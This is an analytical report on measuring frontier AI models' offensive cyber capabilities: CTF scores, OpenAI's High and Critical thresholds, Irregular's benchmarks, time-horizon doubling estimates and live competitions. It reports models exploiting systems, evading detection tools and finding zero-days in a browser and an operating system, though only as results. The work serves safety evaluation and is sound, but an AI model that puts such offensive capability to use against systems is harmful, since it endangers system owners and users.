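OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) confirms both figures. The number of attempts was the same in August and November, and OpenAI's published history of its cyber tests lists no change to the CTF challenges between those months. The comparison doesn't name a difficulty level, but both scores are probably for professional challenges.

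The 49-point gain is relative to GPT-5, but OpenAI's older o3 had the highest score on professional challenges in the August tests, so the improvement over the best earlier model was smaller.

The largest known difference is in how long the agent could work. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was OpenAI's first model trained to use compaction, which lets it keep working across several context windows. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) reports that the company let it use up to 10 windows. OpenAI considers the model's ability to handle long tasks one of the main causes of its improvement. That improvement comes partly from a real gain in ability, due to the compaction training, and partly from a larger budget. Running the same model with a single window would have helped separate the two, but OpenAI did not report such a test.

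Irregular tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at about the same time, without making full use of compaction, and found no improvement over GPT-5:

| Irregular's challenges | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, solved | 17 of 18 | 17 of 18 |
| Medium, solved | 11 of 17 | 9 of 17 |
| Hard, solved | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

Irregular had the software for compaction but too little time to experiment with it. The two companies also used different tasks, so compaction may not explain the whole difference in their results. Still, a reader who saw only Irregular's results would have concluded that OpenAI's models had made no progress in cyber since August. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews such evidence, recommended harder cyber tests and more attention to elicitation when outside companies do the testing.

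### The High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy for matching safeguards to a model's most dangerous capabilities. OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. A model could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice.

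A model reaches the much more demanding Critical level if it can independently find and exploit previously unknown flaws (zero-days) of every severity in many hardened, critical systems. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal.

#### CTFs as an alarm for High

OpenAI tested for High capability using professional CTFs, CVE-Bench and a cyber range. CVE-Bench measures how consistently a model can exploit known types of flaw in real web applications, and the cyber range tests longer attacks on a simulated network. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) describes excellent results on all three as "necessary but not sufficient" for a High rating. CTF results could therefore help rule out High capability but not prove it.

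If a low score will be used to justify lighter safeguards, underestimating the model is more dangerous than overestimating it, which is a good reason to use a generous measure like pass@12.

OpenAI kept GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High. It judged the model's 76% CTF score strong but short of its threshold for potentially High capability, so its bar for CTFs must have been higher. In December 2025, GPT-5.2-Codex achieved OpenAI's best professional CTF result to date, but OpenAI also kept it below High because its reviewers found the model's overall performance too inconsistent.

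GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model OpenAI treated as High, in February 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking followed in March. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) explains that the company could not be certain the model had High capability, but could no longer rule it out because the model had passed every "canary threshold", a warning level on each of the tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.4-Thinking Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes the rating as a conservative posture for deployment, so "High" does not prove that a model can automate a whole attack.

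OpenAI also treated the three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna, as High. Sol and Terra could find flaws and build pieces of exploits, but in testing they could not carry out complete attacks on hardened targets by themselves.

#### Critical without the old CTFs

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in GPT-6 Astra, which was still in development. It paused any internal work with the model that did not meet its new security requirements. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra had become its first model to reach the Critical threshold. *Path to Astra* (2026) says OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its protections, and planned to give only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber capabilities at first.

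OpenAI did not use its old CTF set for this rating. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company had retired it along with CVE-Bench because both were saturated. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, one of the replacements, but OpenAI suspects contamination. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and used it to complete the task. OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff, and Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

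OpenAI's new internal test, Sandbox Bench, still uses hidden flags. All but one of its 22 CTF-style challenges involve zero-days in software similar to what OpenAI uses internally. These flaws are undisclosed, so the models can't have read published solutions to them. Astra recovered the flag in 10 challenges and Sol in one.

OpenAI also had experts supervise long runs in which Astra attacked a real browser and operating system. Astra had the source code and up to 64 helper agents, but the experts could not give it ideas or direction. It built a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts found that this version of the browser lacked some production defences, and Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In the operating system, it found several previously unknown flaws and gained higher privileges within 12 hours.

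### Irregular's Atomic challenges

Irregular, formerly called Pattern Labs, has tested OpenAI's models since at least GPT-5. Each of its Atomic challenges has a single objective and a hidden flag, like a conventional CTF. The challenges cover vulnerability research and exploitation, simulated network attacks, and evasion (avoiding detection by security and monitoring tools).

Irregular scores the difficulty of its challenges with a framework called SOLVE. The hard tier is meant to match the work of advanced or expert security researchers, such as combining several flaws or analysing an undocumented network protocol. Irregular reports that success on this tier stayed near zero until mid-2025 and rose to roughly 60% by late that year. These rates are averages over the best models at the time, so any one of those models could have done better or worse.

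The rise is impressive, but the test conditions also changed. Irregular attributes the rise to better scaffolds, reasoning and training data. It also raised the turn limit from 50 per challenge for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 1,000 for GPT-5.2-Codex in December. In the August test, GPT-5 solved none of four hard challenges. Irregular observed that it sometimes identified the right approach but did not follow it, either because it rated the approach as unlikely to work or because it switched to simpler ideas. More turns give an agent more time to return to an approach it has dropped.

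The average success rates for OpenAI's models show which skills improved:

| Model and date of test | Network attacks | Vulnerability research and exploitation | Evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 49% | 35% | 51% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | 37% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, December 2025 | 79% | 80% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking, March 2026 | 88% | 73% | 48% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 100% | 100% | 52% |

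The first two rows include easy challenges. GPT-5.2-Codex attempted only medium and hard ones, and the later tests also seem to have left out the easy tier. The table may therefore understate the models' progress, although the higher turn limit has the opposite effect.

Evasion scores hardly changed. The harder mix of tasks may hide some improvement, but GPT-6 Astra scored only one point higher than GPT-5.6 Sol when Irregular compared them directly. Models have become much better at breaking into these test systems without becoming clearly better at avoiding detection. An average over all three domains would hide this difference, even though the success of a real attack could depend on stealth.

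Successes were already fairly cheap in December 2025, when GPT-5.2-Codex's average cost per success was $5.90 for vulnerability research and exploitation, $17.90 for evasion and $32.80 for network attacks.

### CyScenarioBench: many steps toward one goal

CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can carry out a multi-stage operation. The model must plan, choose between branches, respect constraints and recover from mistakes. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* argues that tests of single tasks miss this ability, because an attacker in a real operation must link many tasks together.

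The early results support that argument. GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded in about 80% of its attempts in two of the three Atomic domains but solved no CyScenarioBench scenarios. GPT-5.4 Thinking solved all five hard Atomic challenges at least once, but its average success rate on the scenarios was 11%, and it solved 5 of the 11 scenarios at least once.

Some drop is to be expected even if a model handles every step equally well. An agent with an 80% chance of completing each of ten steps would finish all ten only 11% of the time if it could not retry. Real agents can often retry, so this calculation may exaggerate the effect. Irregular also found that GPT-5.4's performance worsened when it had to keep its reasoning consistent over a long sequence, which a test of separate steps would not detect.

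### FrontierCyber: real systems with no planted flaw

Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a benchmark that departs further from the usual CTF. The agent faces a real system, such as a phone, a database or widely used software, and has a fixed goal, such as reading a protected file. Irregular plants no flaw and doesn't tell the agent where to look, but it hides a flag or similar marker that the agent can obtain only by achieving the goal. This keeps scoring objective. A minority of solutions may still draw on public knowledge, because the suite includes some older software versions with known flaws.

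Irregular also plants markers that can reveal partial progress. On a phone, for example, it may install an app with a unique name that a browser has no legitimate way to learn. If an agent with access only to the browser mentions that name in its reasoning, it has probably found a flaw, even if it never reaches the flag.

#### Estimating difficulty without a known solution

In an ordinary CTF, the author knows the solution and can judge how hard it is. FrontierCyber's authors have to predict the difficulty. They consider factors such as how complex the system is, how closely researchers have already examined it, how strong its defences are and how many flaws an attacker would probably have to combine. For physical devices, they start with the score of the most similar software target and multiply it:

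device score = software score × factor for the point of entry × factor for the objective × factor for the device's settings

The scores place each challenge in one of four levels: Easy, Medium, Hard or Elite. After the runs, Irregular checks its predictions against the solutions and partial progress it observed.

The difficulty predictions seem rough so far. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the Easy challenges, 15% of the Medium and 17% of the Hard, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Solving a Hard challenge is therefore not necessarily more impressive than solving a Medium one, which is why Irregular recommends judging a model by its results across the whole suite.

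The benchmark also changes as companies patch their software and flaws become public, so Irregular compares models only on the same version of the suite and at the same time. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges (about 10%) in its first assessment and 34 of 226 (15%) in September, but that increase doesn't show that the model improved.

### The September 2026 comparison

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares Astra with Sol on all three suites:

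| Suite | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic: network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic: vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic: evasion | 51% | 52% |
| CyScenarioBench, average success | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber: Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber: Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber: Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber: Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra solved 20 of the 22 Atomic challenges at least once. Sol had solved all 22 in its earlier assessment, so Astra might seem weaker by this count alone. The two challenges Astra never solved must have been in evasion, because it succeeded on every attempt in the other two domains.

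Astra solved 86 FrontierCyber challenges and Sol solved 34, but the Atomic suite had little room left to show an improvement. CTF-style scores near 100% can hide such a gap, as Cybench's did for Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. On CyScenarioBench, where Sol's score also left plenty of room for improvement, Astra's average success rate was more than double Sol's.

Lack of skill may not fully explain the gap between Astra's 100% on two Atomic domains and its 38% on FrontierCyber. Every Atomic challenge has a solution, but some FrontierCyber challenges may have none that any attacker could find. The 38% therefore depends both on how often a usable flaw exists and on how often the model finds and exploits it. This is closer to a real attacker's situation, but it makes failures harder to interpret.

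The zero success rate on the Elite challenges is weak evidence of a limit, both for the same reason and because there are only seven of them. With no successes in seven, the true success rate could be as high as about 41%, at 95% confidence.

Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, whereas OpenAI rated Astra Critical partly because of its attacks on a hardened browser and operating system. These findings can both be correct, because the targets differed and OpenAI gave the model many helper agents and more than a day to work on the browser. But the Critical rating depends heavily on OpenAI's own long experiments, which outsiders would find difficult to repeat.

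### Best-harness scores

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports FrontierCyber results as "best-harness" success rates, meaning the success rate with whichever harness, or scaffold, performed best. Irregular's September report does not repeat the definition, but it probably uses the same method.

Suppose one scaffold solves challenges 1 to 3 out of ten and another solves challenges 4 and 5. The best-harness score is 30%, the average is 25%, and counting every challenge that either scaffold solved gives 50%. Best-harness reporting therefore gives a higher score than averaging but a lower one than combining all the successes.

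An attacker can also try several scaffolds and keep the best, so this measure makes sense for assessing risk. But luck tends to inflate the best score. If three scaffolds each have a true success rate of 20%, and their results are independent with a standard error of 4 points, the best of the three will score about 23% on average. Scoring the chosen scaffold on held-out challenges would avoid this. A best-scaffold score is also not directly comparable with another company's average, particularly if the companies tried different numbers of scaffolds.

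### Irregular's ties to the laboratories

Irregular describes OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models it tests, as partners, and OpenAI invited it to assess GPT-5. These partnerships give Irregular access to models before release and, for some tests, to versions without the usual cyber safeguards, which outside researchers rarely get. They also give it a reason to stay on good terms with the laboratories. As with AISI's private tasks, outsiders can't check the challenges.

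Irregular's conclusions do not always match OpenAI's. It found no improvement in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max when OpenAI was reporting a large one, and OpenAI published Irregular's finding in its own system card. AISI, a government body, provides a partial check, but its tests are not fully independent of Irregular, which helped build AISI's advanced tasks and worked with it on the token-budget experiment.

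## Time-horizon studies: turning success rates into a rate of progress

A success rate applies only to the suite that produced it, and it stops being informative once models solve nearly every task. A time horizon is the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes at a stated success rate such as 50% or 80%. Researchers can plot horizons against release dates and estimate how long they take to double. In February 2026, AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for cyber tasks. Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation, published an estimate of 5.7 months that spring. By May, the best models were solving AISI's longest tasks so reliably that the method could hardly set an upper limit on their horizons.

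### From success rates to a horizon

METR introduced the method for software tasks in March 2025, and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the steps. The evaluator first assigns each task an expert time, which is how long a skilled person takes to complete it. METR pays skilled people to attempt most of its tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so successes in one hour and four hours give an expert time of two hours. For tasks without reliable timings, METR uses estimates or its own testers' times.

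The evaluator then runs the model on every task and fits a logistic curve, a smooth S-shaped curve that falls as tasks get longer:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × log₂(h / t)))

P(t) is the predicted success rate on a task that takes an expert time t. The fit gives h, the 50% horizon, and k, the slope, which sets how steeply success falls each time the task length doubles.

Take an invented model with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.7. The formula predicts 50% success on 60-minute tasks, 67% on 30-minute tasks and 33% on two-hour tasks. The 80% horizon is

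h / 2^(ln 4 / k) = 60 / 2^1.98 ≈ 15 minutes

With a slope of 0.35 and the same 50% horizon, the 80% horizon would be only about 4 minutes, so readers need to know the slope to convert one horizon into the other.

The curve comes from item response theory, which exam designers use to place students' ability and questions' difficulty on one scale. Peters (2025) explains in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* that METR's main idea was to measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human.

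A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, so a model's chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest.

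To estimate the rate of progress, the evaluator plots the horizons of the leading models against their release dates and fits an exponential curve. If the horizon doubles every D months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/D) in a year.

### AISI's two estimates

AISI applied the method to its narrow cyber suite, the same tasks it sorts into four tiers by experience. It timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. Its published horizons are for 80% success with at most 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

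In November 2025, AISI estimated that horizons were doubling every 8 months, at both 50% and 80% reliability. By February 2026, its estimate for 80% reliability was 4.7 months. The difference is large when it compounds:

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | 16 minutes becomes, after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 45 minutes | About 2 hours |
| 4.7 months | 5.9 times | 94 minutes | About 9 hours |

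AISI tested the February estimate by leaving out one model at a time. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single model was responsible for the trend. This range is not a confidence interval, and it does not account for mistakes in the expert times or the possibility that a different set of tasks would have given a different trend. The estimate had also fallen by more than 40% in three months, far more than leaving out any single model changed it.

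Part of that fall may come from the choice of starting date. AISI's May 2026 post starts the 4.7-month trend in late 2024, when reasoning models appeared, but gives no starting date for the 8-month estimate. If the earlier estimate included older models, the two figures cover partly different periods.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. Sonnet 4.5's 80% horizon was 16 minutes in September 2025, and a doubling time of 4.7 months would put the horizon at about 40 minutes by April 2026. In AISI's May results, Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. AISI could not tell whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

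The Mythos Preview result came from a newer checkpoint than the one in AISI's April report. AISI said only that later versions of the same model can perform better without a new release, although Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) described this as the model "already improving on its own". The change of checkpoint complicates the trend, because one model name and release date can refer to two different levels of ability.

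Epoch AI found a similar jump without using human completion times. On its index of cyber benchmarks, the partners' version of Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). The index includes AISI's CTF results, so it is not a fully independent check. But much of Mythos Preview's lead came from other tests, including two on exploiting real software flaws, so AISI's six long tasks are not the only evidence for a jump.

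### Why AISI keeps a cap that lowers the scores

AISI keeps its 2.5-million-token cap and simple scaffold to compare models over time, although it acknowledges that this setup understates what models can do. Without the cap, success rates are also too high for AISI to calculate a horizon, because a logistic fit depends on failures becoming more common as tasks get longer. If a model does as well on 12-hour tasks, the longest in the suite, as on 10-minute ones, the fitted slope is close to zero. The formula for the 80% horizon divides by that slope, so a tiny change in the data could change the estimate from days to years.

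AISI could raise the cap and add harder tasks, but it would then have to retest the older models to extend the trend line. That isn't always possible. Peters wanted to include GPT-4 and early Gemini and Claude models in his study, but their developers no longer offered them to the public.

A fixed cap, however, favors models that use fewer tokens. A model that reasons at length before each command uses up its 2.5 million tokens sooner than an equally skilled model that writes little, so the capped horizon measures both a model's ability and how efficiently it uses tokens. The cap probably also makes progress look slower than it is, since AISI finds that recent models gain disproportionately from higher limits. The 4.7-month figure is best read as the rate of improvement at a small, constant budget.

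### How good are the expert times?

The longest tasks influence the best models' horizons the most, but AISI has only a few human timings for the six longest. A larger sample of tasks might include long ones that are much harder, or easier, for models.

If the six tasks were a random sample of long cyber tasks, succeeding on all six would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 54%. Mythos Preview's results alone therefore don't establish that it would reach 80% on other tasks of that length.

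Expert time may also be a poor measure of difficulty for the newest models. Most of GPT-5.5's failures on AISI's expert tier must have been on tasks that take experts less than eight hours, so something other than length must have made them hard, perhaps an unusual skill they require.

METR has the same shortage of human timings. As of the January 2026 update of its task suite, it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more (METR, 2026). METR also says its times probably overestimate how long an expert would take, because the people it hires have less context than someone who does such work every day.

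Errors in the expert times affect the horizon more than the doubling time. If every expert time in a suite is twice the true value, every model's horizon is twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time is unchanged. The doubling time changes only if the percentage error varies with task length. For example, if the times are correct for one-minute tasks but twice the true value for eight-hour tasks, a model series that seems to have progressed from one minute to eight hours (8.9 doublings) has progressed only to four hours (7.9 doublings). The true doubling time is then about 13% longer than the measured one.

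### Lyptus Research's study

The Lyptus study covers models from GPT-2, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, released in February 2026. Clark (2026) lists its seven benchmarks in *Import AI 452*. InterCode-CTF, NYU CTF Bench and Cybench are CTF sets, CyBashBench and NL2Bash consist of short command-line tasks, and CVE-Bench and CyberGym use known flaws in real software. Ten offensive security professionals helped set the expert times for 291 tasks.

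Lyptus found that horizons had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, or every 5.7 months counting only models released since 2024. GPT-5.3 Codex and Opus 4.6 reached 50% horizons of 3.1 and 3.2 hours, above both trendlines. GLM-5, the most recent open-weight model in the study, was 5.7 months behind the leading closed models. Since this lag equals the post-2024 doubling time, its horizon was about half of theirs.

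The main results used a limit of 2 million tokens. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when Lyptus raised the limit to 10 million. At the study's rate of 5.7 months per doubling, that increase equals ten months of progress.

Some of this gain may come from retrying, though. According to the summary site *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, Lyptus reran only the tasks that the model had failed. If each rerun was a fresh attempt, the model got a second chance at its failures but did not have to repeat its successes. Even if the extra tokens had no effect, a task with a 29% chance of success per try would have a 50% chance of at least one success in two tries. With a slope of 0.7, as in the invented example, this would make the 50% horizon about 2.4 times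 as long. The real effect of retrying was probably smaller, because second tries don't help on tasks that a model can never solve. Rerunning the same failures at 2 million tokens would have measured that effect.

The 10.5-hour result is good evidence that the Lyptus researchers underestimated GPT-5.3 Codex's ability. They also took it as a sign that they were underestimating the rate of progress, but to conclude that, they would need to know how much older models gain from 10 million tokens. If every model's horizon tripled, the doubling time would stay the same.

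### Peters's study of July 2025

Sean Peters, a software engineer, had tried the method on cyber tasks the previous year as a self-funded project. He used 552 tasks from five datasets, ranging from commands that take an expert about a second to the 25-hour Cybench challenge. Each model had one attempt at each task, with at most 15 tool calls on InterCode-CTF and 25 on NYU CTF Bench and Cybench. He estimated that the 50% horizon was doubling about every five months and was about six minutes for the best models.

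Peters called the study a rough research note and acknowledged its weaknesses. He had no professional timings, so he estimated most of the expert times with help from an AI model. Two-thirds of the tasks were short command-line exercises, and every long task was a CTF. Some benchmark tasks turned out to be impossible to solve. The small model o4-mini did slightly better than o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which he attributed to chance.

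In November 2025, Peters announced in *Extending Cyber Task Horizons* that he and Jack Payne would extend the work with professional time estimates, three to five runs per task, and two more benchmarks, CVE-Bench and CyberGym. The Lyptus study uses those two benchmarks and all five of Peters's original datasets, including CyBashBench, which he built. It therefore looks like a continuation of his work, so the two studies shouldn't count as independent confirmation of each other.

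### Why the numbers differ

| Study | Source of expert times | Limit per attempt | Example of a horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Timings for over a third of tasks, estimates for the rest | 2.5 million tokens | 16 minutes at 80% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 4.7 months since late 2024 |
| Lyptus | Estimates calibrated by ten professionals | 2 million tokens | 3.1 hours at 50% (GPT-5.3 Codex) | 5.7 months since 2024, 9.8 since 2019 |
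| Peters | AI-assisted estimates, with competition times for Cybench | 15 or 25 tool calls | 6 minutes at 50% (best models of mid-2025) | About 5 months since 2019 |

Much of the gap between AISI's 16 minutes and Lyptus's three hours comes from different success thresholds and model release dates. With a slope of 0.7, a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of about 47 minutes. GPT-5.3 Codex also came out more than four months after Sonnet 4.5, and on AISI's trend a 16-minute horizon would grow to about 30 minutes in that time. Differences in tasks and expert times could easily explain the remaining gap.

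Peters's six-minute horizon is harder to reconcile with Lyptus's result. Working backwards from 3.1 hours at 5.7 months per doubling gives a horizon of nearly an hour for the best models of spring 2025, about nine times what Peters measured. His tight limit on tool calls is one likely reason. In the US institute's Cybench tests, every model scored significantly lower with a limit of 15 messages than with a limit of 100. Another likely reason is that Peters based his estimates on Cybench's first-solve times, which come from the fastest of many strong teams. When a commenter raised this, Peters agreed that it could be a significant cause of his low horizons.

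Peters's five-month doubling time covers the whole period since 2019, so it should be compared with Lyptus's 9.8 months for that period rather than with the two later estimates, which it seems to match. Peters and Lyptus differ mostly on the oldest models. Counting back from six minutes at five months per doubling gives GPT-2 a horizon of a few hundredths of a second, far shorter than any task in the study. The Decoder reports Lyptus's horizon for GPT-2 as about 30 seconds. When a model fails almost every task, its horizon depends on how far the fitted curve extends beyond the data, and one such estimate at the start of a trend can greatly change the slope.

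AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months and Lyptus's of 5.7 months are therefore the better evidence about recent progress. Training data could have made progress look faster than it was in the Lyptus study, because its tasks are public and newer models have had more opportunity to see the solutions. AISI keeps its tasks private and still found a slightly faster rate, so contamination is unlikely to explain most of the growth. AISI also calculated a similar doubling time from METR's software results, 4.2 months at 80% reliability since late 2024, or 4 months with Mythos Preview included. METR's suite includes some cyber tasks, but most of its tasks don't involve attacking systems.

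These figures describe past results and are not forecasts. AISI calls its exponential curve an imperfect model of those results, and three months of new releases changed its doubling-time estimate from 8 months to 4.7.

### Since May 2026

AISI does not appear to have published a new doubling time since its May post. Its July comparison of open and closed models used success rates and release dates instead of time horizons. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* later made a similar comparison on Epoch AI's index and placed GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model, 6 to 7 months behind the closed frontier. That is close to Lyptus's estimate of 5.7 months for GLM-5, although the two methods are quite different.

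Newer models have continued to improve. On 2 December, Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten AISI's hardest simulated network. Nobody has published a cyber time horizon for either model, and AISI's existing tasks are probably too short to measure one.

Software evaluators have run into the same limit. METR's *February 2026 progress report* described its newly expanded suite as nearly saturated, and since May METR has warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

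Longer tasks would make the method usable again, but timing people on them is expensive. Timing three experts on each of twenty 40-hour tasks would take 2,400 hours, more than one person works in a year. If horizons double every 4.7 months, models could go from a 10-hour horizon to a 40-hour one in less than ten months, so an evaluator would have to start building the next set of tasks almost as soon as the last one was ready.

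## Live competitions and comparisons with people

Live competitions are an easier way to collect human solve times, because many teams attempt the same challenges at once and the organiser's server records each solve. The challenges are also new, so no model can have memorised their solutions. In 2025, AI entrants outranked about 90% or more of the teams in several open competitions. By 2026, many of the leading human teams were also using agents, so their results no longer measured unaided human performance.

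A model can't have memorised the flags for new challenges, but it may already know the methods needed to solve them. According to Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026), a first-hand account from a security consultancy, easier challenges tend to be small variations on older ones with public explanations. Evaluators also get only one chance at a live event, because teams publish their solutions afterwards. That leaves little time for the repeated attempts needed to tell a small difference in performance from luck.

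### Palisade's two open contests

In March 2025, Palisade Research invited outside teams to compete to get the best performance from AI models. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* describes two events held with the training company Hack The Box.

AI vs. Humans had 20 challenges, lasted 48 hours and offered $7,500 in prizes to attract AI teams. Palisade made it easy for agents to enter by using only cryptography and reverse engineering challenges that an agent could solve on its own machine. It set the difficulty so that its React&Plan agent, from the earlier InterCode-CTF study, would solve about half of them. A week later, some of the same agents entered Cyber Apocalypse, a much larger annual contest with 62 challenges in many categories.

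| Agent | Entered by | AI vs. Humans: solved of 20 | Rank | Cyber Apocalypse: solved of 62 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | Security startup | 19 | 20 | 20 | 859 |
| Claude Code | Palisade | 19 | 21 | 5 | 2,496 |
| FCT | AI laboratory | 19 | 30 | – | – |
| Imperturbable | Individual | 19 | 33 | – | – |
| Cyagent | Researchers | 18 | 34 | – | – |
| Project S1ngularity | Individual | 14 | 65 | – | – |
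| React&Plan | Palisade | 14 | 66 | 2 | 3,199 |
| Aider | Palisade | – | – | 3 | 2,953 |

AI vs. Humans had 403 teams, of which 158 solved at least one challenge. Cyber Apocalypse had 8,129 teams with 18,369 players, and 3,994 of those teams solved at least one challenge.

Palisade argues that open contests can find abilities that an evaluator's own scaffold misses. If it had tested only React&Plan, it would have reported 14 solved challenges in the smaller event instead of 19. But Palisade also matched the best outside score itself, using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, with little more than a prompt for CTFs, so an evaluator could have found most of that gain by trying a second agent in-house.

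Cyber Apocalypse supports the argument better. About two-thirds of its challenges required the agent to interact with another machine, which Palisade's software was not designed to do. Palisade's best agent solved 8% of the challenges and CAI solved 32%, so an evaluator who had only Palisade's agents would have measured a success rate a quarter of CAI's.

Palisade also cites an older case in which Google's Project Zero team modified the agent and improved on the success rates Meta had reported for its CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, from 5% to 100% on one kind of memory-safety test and from 24% to 76% on another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also says that outside groups have reportedly used scaffolds to reveal more cyber capability than developers measured before release.

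But an open contest works only if capable teams enter. Palisade invited nine offensive-security startups to AI vs. Humans and none accepted, although CAI's developers volunteered. Only two AI teams entered Cyber Apocalypse, one of them Palisade. The best result from so few entrants is only a lower limit on what the models could do.

Palisade estimated from the Cyber Apocalypse data that the agents had a 50% time horizon of about one hour. It measured human times from when a participant first opened a challenge to when they submitted the flag. These times include breaks, which makes the tasks look longer, but leave out people who gave up, which makes them look shorter. The estimate is close to the nearly one hour that Lyptus's trend implies for the best models of that spring, and far above Peters's six minutes.

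### GPT-5 and the meaning of a rank

Later in 2025, Palisade tried a simpler set-up in harder competitions. In *GPT-5 at CTFs*, Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) pasted challenges into ChatGPT or used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. When ChatGPT's solution didn't work, they showed it the error message. The results are therefore for GPT-5 with a person relaying messages, not for a fully autonomous agent.

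GPT-5 finished 25th of 368 active teams in the ASIS qualifier, one of the year's most highly rated events. That placed it between the teams then ranked third and seventh in the world. It finished 49th of 474 in CorCTF and 43rd of 518 in the snakeCTF qualifier.

Reworr and colleagues go too far in concluding that publicly available AI outperforms 93% of human experts in elite competitions. GPT-5 solved 10 challenges across all three events, an average of between three and four per event. If that was enough to beat 90% of the field, most competitors must have solved very few challenges. Open qualifiers attract beginners and casual players as well as experts, and top teams may not put their full effort into them.

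The percentage also depends on which teams the evaluator counts. GPT-5 placed 25th at ASIS, which is in the top 7% of teams that solved at least one challenge and the top 4% of the 715 that registered. CAI placed 20th in AI vs. Humans, which is in the top 5% of registered teams but the top 13% of active ones.

A model can rank high in a competition while failing most of the tasks. In OpenAI's August tests, GPT-5 solved 27% of professional challenges even with 12 attempts at each. It could still outrank most teams in an event where those teams solved a smaller share.

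Speed comparisons have a similar problem. GPT-5 took 35 minutes on one cryptography challenge that only 32 teams solved. Those teams had a median time of 5 hours and 52 minutes, and the fastest took 25 minutes. The clock for the human teams started when the organisers published the challenge, so, like Cybench's first-solve times, their times can include hours when nobody was working on it.

An agent's ranking also depends on how long the event lasts. GPT-5 was in the top three for a third of the ASIS competition but finished 25th. An agent may quickly solve every challenge it can and then make no more progress while human teams keep working. With the same challenges, GPT-5 could have placed much higher in a six-hour contest than in a two-day one.

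### How much lower are scores on new tasks?

Lee, Bae and Yun of the South Korean university KAIST ran agents in five online competitions in 2025 for their paper *CTFusion*. The agents shared one team account to avoid filling the scoreboard with extra teams. Software between the agents and the competition server kept a separate record for each agent and forwarded only the first correct flag for each challenge, so one agent's success didn't stop the others from attempting the same challenge.

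The agents solved an average of 6.3% of the live challenges and 14.4% of 180 older challenges from NYU CTF Bench. All three models did at least twice as well on the older challenges.

One possible reason is that the models had memorised solutions to the old tasks, which date from 2017 to 2023. All three models had training data from after that period. Another possible reason is that the tasks differed in difficulty. CTFtime, a site that ranks competitions and teams, gave the two groups of events broadly similar weights, but a weight describes a whole event and is only a rough guide to the difficulty of its individual tasks.

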